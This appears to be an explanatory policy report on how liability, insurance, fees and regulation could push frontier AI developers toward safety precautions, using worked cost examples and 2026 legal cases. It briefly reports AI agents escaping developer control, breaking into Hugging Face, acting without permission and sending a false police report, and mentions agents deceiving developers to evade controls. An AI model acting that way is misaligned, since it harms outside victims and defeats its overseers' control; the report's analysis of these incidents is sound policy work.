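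Lawsuits can lead a company to stop selling a product even if it wins them. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek sold jaw implants that failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on lawyers, and it and other suppliers stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants.

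*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these suits. Implant patents fell sharply, but the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress gave the suppliers more protection from lawsuits.

A frontier developer is in DuPont's position when a small company builds a medical chatbot on its model. If the small company can't pay an injured patient, the patient has a strong reason to sue the developer, and Garcia's case suggests that a court might allow the suit. A developer that earned little from medical chatbots might stop supplying models for them.

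Lawsuits can threaten the supply of a product that also brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it, as happened with vaccines. In the early 1980s, many parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, claiming it had caused brain damage. Later research largely failed to support the claim, but by then several companies had left the market, prices had risen and doctors feared shortages. A shortage would have endangered other people as well as the children who missed the vaccine, because vaccinated children are less likely to infect those around them.

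In 1986, Congress created a no-fault fund, paid for by a tax on each vaccine dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The fund helped keep companies in the market. But careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax on a dose, so the fund does little to reward safety and leaves it mostly to regulators. A similar fund for AI would compensate victims but give the developer in the worked example no reason to spend $3 billion on the precaution.

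### Which AI harms resemble these cases?

Liability seems to have worked best where victims could trace the harm, accidents happened often enough to reveal who was careless, and the defendant could pay. AI harms vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Harm | Can victims trace it to a developer? | Does it happen often? | Could a large developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Often, from saved conversations, though the cause of a suicide is hard to prove | Yes | Yes |
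| A criminal uses a model to write fraudulent messages | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| A developer's agents break into another company | Sometimes | Several times in 2026 | Yes, so far |
| A terrorist uses a model to start a pandemic | Perhaps not | No | No |
| A model causes $20 trillion of harm by itself | Perhaps, if investigators and courts still function | No | About 5% of it |

Suppose a developer's agents cause 1,000 break-ins a year that cost $1 million each, and a $100 million safeguard would halve the number. If the developer had to pay for every break-in, the safeguard would save it $500 million a year, and it would know within months whether the safeguard worked. Liability should work well in this case, as it apparently did in factories.

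Liability would work much less well if victims rarely claimed. If only one victim in ten identified the developer and won compensation, the safeguard would save the developer $50 million a year, so the developer would refuse to spend $100 million on it. This could easily happen, since Hugging Face's investigators couldn't identify OpenAI's agents. Developers could make their agents easier to identify, but they have little reason to do so voluntarily if it only brings them more lawsuits.

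Catastrophes are so rare that they provide almost no experience to learn from. Even over 20 releases like the one in the worked example, a careless developer would have a 98% chance of causing no catastrophe and a careful one 99%, so customers and courts could not tell them apart by their records.

A liable company would also run out of money. The US government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical for cleaning up toxic sites, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction. BP, a much richer company, has paid more than $60 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The catastrophe in the worked example would cost about 300 times as much.

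Weil's near-miss damages are meant to make rare catastrophes more like ordinary accidents. The evidence from pollution and workplaces makes it plausible that developers would respond to such charges if they could pay them. But the companies in those studies were paying for past harm or for cleaning up waste already in the ground, so the studies don't test whether juries can set sensible damages for a disaster that never occurred.

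## Can insurance price and reduce AI risk?

Workers' compensation probably made factories safer because insurers charged dangerous employers more. Compulsory liability insurance could give frontier developers a similar incentive. It would also address the judgment-proof problem. The developer in the worked example has only $1 trillion, so it can ignore the other $19 trillion of damage it might do. If the law required it to insure against the full $20 trillion before releasing its model, it would have to pay for the whole risk in advance.

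An insurer that charged only the expected cost of claims would charge $20 billion to cover a release without the precaution and $10 billion to cover one with it. Taking the $3 billion precaution would cut the developer's premium by $10 billion, which is also the precaution's value to society. Facing these premiums, the developer would act as if it could pay any damages itself, so it would still withhold the model under strict liability. Under negligence law, cover would be cheap if the developer took the precaution, so it would take it and release the model.

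Insurance also makes developers pay for risk according to the insurer's estimate rather than their own. A developer that sincerely put the risk at 1 in 100,000 would still pay a higher premium if the insurer thought the risk was greater. This matters because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, as Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

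Insurers can reduce risk in ways other than setting prices. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several, such as inspecting customers, making them pay part of any loss and refusing to cover those that don't follow certain safety practices. American car insurers also fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute rates cars honestly because the insurers that fund it pay the claims.

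### What could go wrong

Car insurers can base their prices on millions of accidents, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have to work out how one might happen and estimate the probability of each step. Its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it put the risk at 1 in 10,000, the precaution would reduce the premium only from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer wouldn't spend $3 billion on it. If several insurers competed, the one that most underestimated the risk would offer the lowest price.

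Losses from AI may also come all at once. A fire insurer can cover thousands of houses in different towns because few of them will burn down in the same year. But thousands of companies rely on the same few AI models, and a single flaw could harm all of them. According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He is more worried about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims.

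An insurer can be judgment-proof too. If an insurer with $100 billion of capital sold a $20 trillion policy, it could lose only the $100 billion, so it could profitably charge little more than $100 million for cover that ought to cost $20 billion. A law that required insurance would therefore also have to make insurers hold enough capital to pay claims. Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in total in 2025, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

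Insured companies may also become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the developer's own expected losses by $0.5 billion. If the developer were fully insured and the insurer couldn't tell whether it had taken the precaution, taking it would save the developer nothing.

### The market in 2026

Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover their potential liabilities. Specialist insurers think the largest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. Anthropic warned investors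 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

A $50 million policy would make no difference in the worked example. The $3 billion precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, so it would save the insurer only $25,000 in expected claims, and no insurer would insist on it for that amount.

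Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some want to stop providing it to businesses that use AI. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents.

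In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for both bodily injury and harms such as defamation in advertising, while a narrower one leaves physical harm covered. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few customers have lost cover so far, because insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they use the exclusions.

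Companies that had to bear these losses might use AI more carefully and demand safer models. They might also use it less, and society would then lose some of the benefits that developers can't charge for. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a healthier insurance market for this reason.

Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, both have ties to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. A division of Munich Re sells small businesses cover for accidents such as water damage caused by a chatbot's installation instructions. Insurers often run simulations of an AI system before covering it, so even a small policy can lead to an outside check. But Bloomberg Law notes that some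 policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

Some insurance could discourage openness about safety problems. David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested that when staff report a safety issue internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer might in some cases use the report as grounds to deny directors cover for personal liability. That would give directors a strong reason to fix the problem, but perhaps a stronger reason to prevent staff from reporting it.

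### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Some of the best evidence comes from petrol stations, whose underground fuel tanks can leak into groundwater. Many American states ran funds that paid for clean-up and charged owners about the same regardless of their tanks' condition. When one state ended its fund, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were more likely to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced risky tanks before they leaked.

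Insurers could learn from thousands of tank leaks and easily find out how old a tank was. They would find it much harder to tell whether an AI developer had tested a model properly.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. For years insurers competed on price, relied on short questionnaires and learned little about which defences worked. They became stricter after ransomware claims rose around 2020, and many began to require customers' staff to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. Lawyers also advised companies not to write down their findings after a break-in, in case they were sued, so insurers often couldn't learn what had gone wrong. Catastrophic AI risk might never produce the series of smaller claims that made cyber insurers change.

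*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) reviews many such disappointments. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' case, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps competitors that paid nothing, and one that demands expensive precautions may lose customers.

Trout replies that these obstacles should mostly disappear for AI catastrophes. Insurers would have to pool their capital to cover such a large risk, which would leave no competitors to benefit from their research. AI developers couldn't go without cover either, because the law would require it. Trout's 2025 paper concludes that insurers can be especially useful against catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, since market pressure does little to prevent those. It recommends requiring insurance only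 for catastrophic risks and banning insurers that a developer sets up just to insure itself.

That paper combines economic theory with examples and does not measure insurance's effect on AI developers. Trout also works for AIUC, which could gain from mandatory insurance, although AIUC didn't fund the research. The study of fuel tanks shows that risk-based premiums can reduce frequent accidents, but the case for using them against rare catastrophes depends heavily on the example of nuclear power.

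### How nuclear insurance works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power by capping what a plant's operator could owe after an accident. The Act now runs until the end of 2065. Figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Congressional Research Service (2025) show who would pay:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
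| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Beyond that | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

Operators pay for the first layer through yearly premiums. That layer's coverage rose from $450 million to $500 million for large reactors in 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Operators pay for the second layer only if an accident at any reactor uses up the first, which has never happened. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

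A worse accident could easily exhaust all the layers, which total about $16.3 billion. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

An owner's share of the second layer doesn't depend on how safely it runs its own reactors, but the owner has a reason to worry about how safely others run theirs, as a developer would under Friedman's shared liability. After Three Mile Island, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable.

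The institute has real power over its members. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Operators that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the institute. But federal inspectors and public fear of another accident also pressed operators to improve, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

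### Would a liability cap be a subsidy?

Trout's first proposal would apply much of this system to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been, and victims could not sue anyone else. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance for these events.

Victims would know whom to sue and wouldn't have to prove negligence. That would help victims like Hugging Face if the break-in counted as such an event. Insurers would also know that only one company could owe money for each disaster. But a business that used the model recklessly would owe the victims nothing.

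The liability cap is the most controversial part of Price-Anderson. Critics say it is an unjustified subsidy because it spares the nuclear industry the full cost of a major accident, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

Trout adds that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A liability cap well above that limit, combined with compulsory insurance, would make developers responsible for more harm than they are now. Without any cap, premiums might be so high that developers would withhold models that greatly benefit others.

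This reply works only if the cap is higher than what developers could pay. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. In the worked example, a $200 billion cap would reduce the developer's expected cost from $1 billion to $200 million, a large subsidy. The developer would buy the precaution only if the cap were at least $6 trillion. Developers have become much richer since 2024, and Anthropic alone should have had more than $230 billion after its share sales. A legislature could avoid the subsidy by limiting only the compulsory insurance and leaving the developer liable for the rest.

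### The government as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure against disasters that private insurers can't cover. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. In the worked example, the right fee for the full risk would be $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it. The government could charge this without holding $20 trillion in reserve, and could even charge for disasters that would leave nobody to compensate, so the fee would work like a tax.

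A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. Experts would also predict one another's answers, and they would earn more for giving answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. For example, if respondents expected 15% of the group to answer "1 in 500" but 30% did, those who gave that answer would get a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

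Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout would either make the payments for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Independent experts would also greatly outnumber developers. But experts can be honest and wrong, and there have been no catastrophes to check their answers against.

The fee also has to depend on the precautions each developer takes. Trout criticises an older federal programme that based nuclear operators' fees only on their plants' maximum power output, because this gave operators no reason to run the plants more carefully. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer that skipped the $3 billion precaution would pay the same as one that took it, so the survey would also need to cover each developer's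 safeguards.

The government would use some of the money to support safety research that developers chose to fund. If developers gave a project amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, it would receive

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

in total. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, which is the kind each would otherwise leave to the others.

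Trout argues that developers would respond better to these fees than to Weil's punitive damages, because they would know in advance from the fees which risks to reduce. Under Weil's plan, they might prefer to spend the money on good lawyers.

The US government already shares terrorism risk with private insurers. Each year, the Treasury invents a detailed attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The Treasury could do the same for AI without waiting for a real loss. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for frequent smaller losses and federal cover for the largest ones.

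### An insurer owned by the developers

In September 2026 Trout and two colleagues, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The three argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without expert investigation of what went wrong. Kvist co-founded AIUC, so he too has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

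A mutual would have some advantages over an ordinary insurer. Its members understand frontier models better than any outsider, and each would lose money if it tolerated another's poor safeguards. But few of them would risk losing trade secrets or lend their best staff for safety reviews, so the Los Angeles Times article suggests hiring engineers who care about AI safety instead.

The mutual would still be too small to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose seven developers each promised to pay up to $50 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe. Together they could pay $350 billion, less than 2% of the damage in the worked example, and the precaution would reduce their combined expected payments by only $175 million.

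The developers would have far more to lose if a catastrophe led governments to shut down the whole industry. If a shutdown cost each of the seven $1 trillion, they would gain collectively by paying for the precaution, as they would under Friedman's plan. Developers may already share this interest, but none can inspect a rival or make it change its plans. A mutual insurer could do both, as long as its members needed its insurance.

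Nuclear operators must have insurance to run a plant, but no law currently requires AI developers to insure against catastrophes, so a reckless developer could refuse to join a mutual insurer. Trout (2025) thinks developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer unless the government requires them to have cover.

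## Do regulations change what developers do?

A government that can make developers buy insurance can also order them to take precautions, even if they could pay little in damages. So far, governments have mostly ordered developers to publish documents and report incidents. These rules have given officials more information, but there is little evidence that they have changed which models developers release.

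### When rules do better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability and regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each would cost to run.

Companies usually understand their own activities better than officials do, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. A regulator may choose badly. If it required a measure that cost $3 billion but cut the risk by only 5%, the measure would prevent $1 billion of expected harm and leave society $2 billion worse off. Even the right measure would leave society $2 billion worse off if the regulator also imposed it on a model that was ten times safer.

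Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, but less than a factory owner knows about a factory. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, said in November that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Shavell's next two tests are whether the developer could pay for the harm it causes and whether it would be sued. Both favour regulation, since the developer in the worked example could pay for only about 5% of a catastrophe and victims, like Hugging Face, may choose not to sue.

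A liability system costs little to run until somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to watch every company all the time. That is a good reason not to inspect every small business with a chatbot, but there are only a few frontier developers. If an agency to supervise them cost $200 million a year, it would pay for itself by securing the precaution in the worked example once every 35 years, since society would gain $7 billion each time.

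*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. A regulator can set a minimum standard for everyone, and the threat of lawsuits then gives an unusually risky company a reason to do more. This works only if following the rules isn't a complete defence in court. American judges already hold that following industry custom isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugboats had none.

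### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Virkkunen says they must also monitor very capable models after release and have outside experts test them.

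California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most of its duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

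Each company writes its own framework, so SB 53 makes a safety policy binding only until the company changes it. A company that makes a major change has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. It could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Most of it covers only deaths, injuries or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI might argue that the law exempts behaviour in tests designed to elicit it.

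New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed two more bills to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Are the fines large enough?

The developer in the worked example gains $2.5 billion by skipping the precaution. A fine will change its decision only if the developer expects to lose more than that.

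| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum fines needed to reach $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more | 2, if the company has sales of $50 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 834 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 2,500 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 1 million, if there is one defendant |

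Only the European fine is the right size, and its maximum depends on the company's sales. Alphabet, Google's parent, has annual sales of about $400 billion, so it could be fined up to $12 billion. OpenAI's 2025 sales were about $13 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $400 million. A company must also expect to be caught for the fine to deter it. If Alphabet had a 1-in-10 chance of a $12 billion fine, its expected loss would be $1.2 billion, and skipping the precaution would still be more profitable.

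The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that its main duties cover, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A 10% fine would reach $2.5 billion only if a model's computing cost $25 billion.

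Small penalties can add up if a company breaks the law many times. California judges have sometimes counted a separate violation of the Unfair Competition Law for each customer a company misled, and a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. But if a judge counted only 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, its two named companies could owe at most $400,000.

### Stopping a release

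A regulator that can block a model's release can threaten the developer with a much larger loss. If the regulator refused to allow the release until the developer took the precaution, the developer would have to choose between earning $6.5 billion and earning nothing, so it would take the precaution even without a fine. If the risk were 1 in 250, even a careful release would harm society, and the regulator could refuse to allow it at all.

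Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but only in Europe. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the developer's $10 billion, leaving the European market would cost it $2 billion. Skipping the precaution saves it $2.5 billion, so it might leave. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits but remain exposed to a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

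Regulators can also block too much. Preventing the careful release when its risk is 1 in 1,000 would cost society $12 billion. Voters are likely to blame an official who approves a release that leads to disaster, but few would learn about a medicine that nobody developed because an official blocked a release.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

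The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information, so neither company has been fined yet.

The companies may argue that the attacks happened during research, which the Act partly exempts. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If that is right, the Commission can act after an escape but can't make a developer fix a weak test environment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the attacks could show the companies failed to assess risk during internal research.

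When California sued OpenAI in November, it announced no claim directly under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators with subpoenas.

In its public-nuisance claim against OpenAI, California argues that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is asking the judge to make roughly the comparison that the developer in the worked example fails to make. If the judge agrees with the state, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fines. However, judges have little experience of supervising AI research, and the case could take years.

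Four nonprofits filed a similar suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents from several developers acted without permission, including one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits may struggle to show that they qualify.

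### Do inspections work?

Other industries provide better evidence, because researchers have compared companies that inspectors visited with companies they didn't. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied dangerous industries in California, where the state's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. They compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put companies out of business.

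Random selection makes this strong evidence that inspectors can improve safety without doing much economic damage. But an inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and the agency already knows that guards prevent injuries. Nobody knows as well which precautions would prevent an AI catastrophe. The study also measured frequent accidents rather than rare catastrophes.

More inspections don't always help. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that roughly doubling inspections of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hardly changed average pollution. Officials already chose to visit the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

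### Who should pay the auditor?

The same four economists ran a trial in Gujarat that is more relevant to AI. The state required certain plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the customer. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%.

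*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a trial in which researchers changed this system for some of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

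The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. The regulator could also punish a plant as severely as closing it, which gave plants a reason to care about an honest report. An honest report on an AI model would have less effect if the worst consequence were a $1 million fine.

AI developers now mostly choose their own outside evaluators, who also depend on them for access to models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved, but doesn't require the evaluators to be independent. Under a draft federal bill from Anthropic, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic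 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registration alone might not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval and still misreported.

A public body could instead collect a fee from developers, assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of the work. If a thorough evaluation cost $50 million, that would be 0.5% of what the developer in the worked example expects to earn. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few teams can test a frontier model and some have worked closely with particular developers.

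The repeat checks would also reveal less than they did in Gujarat. A second reading at a chimney shows whether the first auditor lied, but no instrument can show whether a model's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A second team could still check that the promised safeguards exist and block the requests they are supposed to, and that the first team didn't leave out an embarrassing test. Honest auditors would be most useful for enforcing precautions that people have already agreed on.

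### Capture, outdated rules and small companies

Regulators can come to serve the industry they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. Companies care a lot about the rules and can pay for lobbyists, while each member of the public has little reason to follow the details. Officials may also rely on the companies for expertise, or hope to work for them later. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts alongside formal compliance.

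AI regulation is vulnerable to industry influence because developers employ so many of the experts. A company that helps to write a law, as Anthropic is doing, can contribute knowledge that legislators lack, but it can also shape the law in its own favour. The industry doesn't always get its way, though. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

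Rules can also go out of date. A law that lists particular tests may force developers to keep running them even once every model passes, and a threshold based on computing power will miss a dangerous model if someone finds a way to train it using less. SB 53 avoids fixed tests by letting companies write their own frameworks, but this also lets them set themselves easy tasks. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's threshold every year from 2027, and the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold as having systemic risk.

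Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warned that differing state laws would burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of a state, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This objection is reasonable for broad laws on privacy or age checks but much weaker for SB 53, which exempts anyone who hasn't trained a very large model and gives frontier developers with less than $500 million of revenue lighter duties. The exemption also has a drawback, because a catastrophe from a small company's model would be just as bad and the company could pay for even less of the damage.

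### What Congress might do

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, but several proposals would let the federal government stop one.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | If developing, releasing or using it internally presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
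| Senate negotiators' draft, September | The government, though a company could challenge the decision in court | If the government judges certain models unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | If there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

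Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which would also require independent audits. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) gives the terms of the Senate draft. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

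The powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft seem designed for emergencies. In the worked example, a careless release costs society $15 billion on average but has only a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe. A judge might well refuse to call that risk near-term or imminent. Anthropic's draft also covers only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The Senate draft could affect more ordinary decisions, because it would create a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Its effect would depend on the penalties and on how courts interpreted that duty.

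The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump can veto them, so any law will probably need Republican support. Members will also have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress.

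### Can states keep their own laws?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act began closer to a ceiling. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, outlined a new version that would set a floor. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him.

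CCIA wants one national standard and estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that its economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of a few rules for frontier developers, which can often use the same safety documents in several states.

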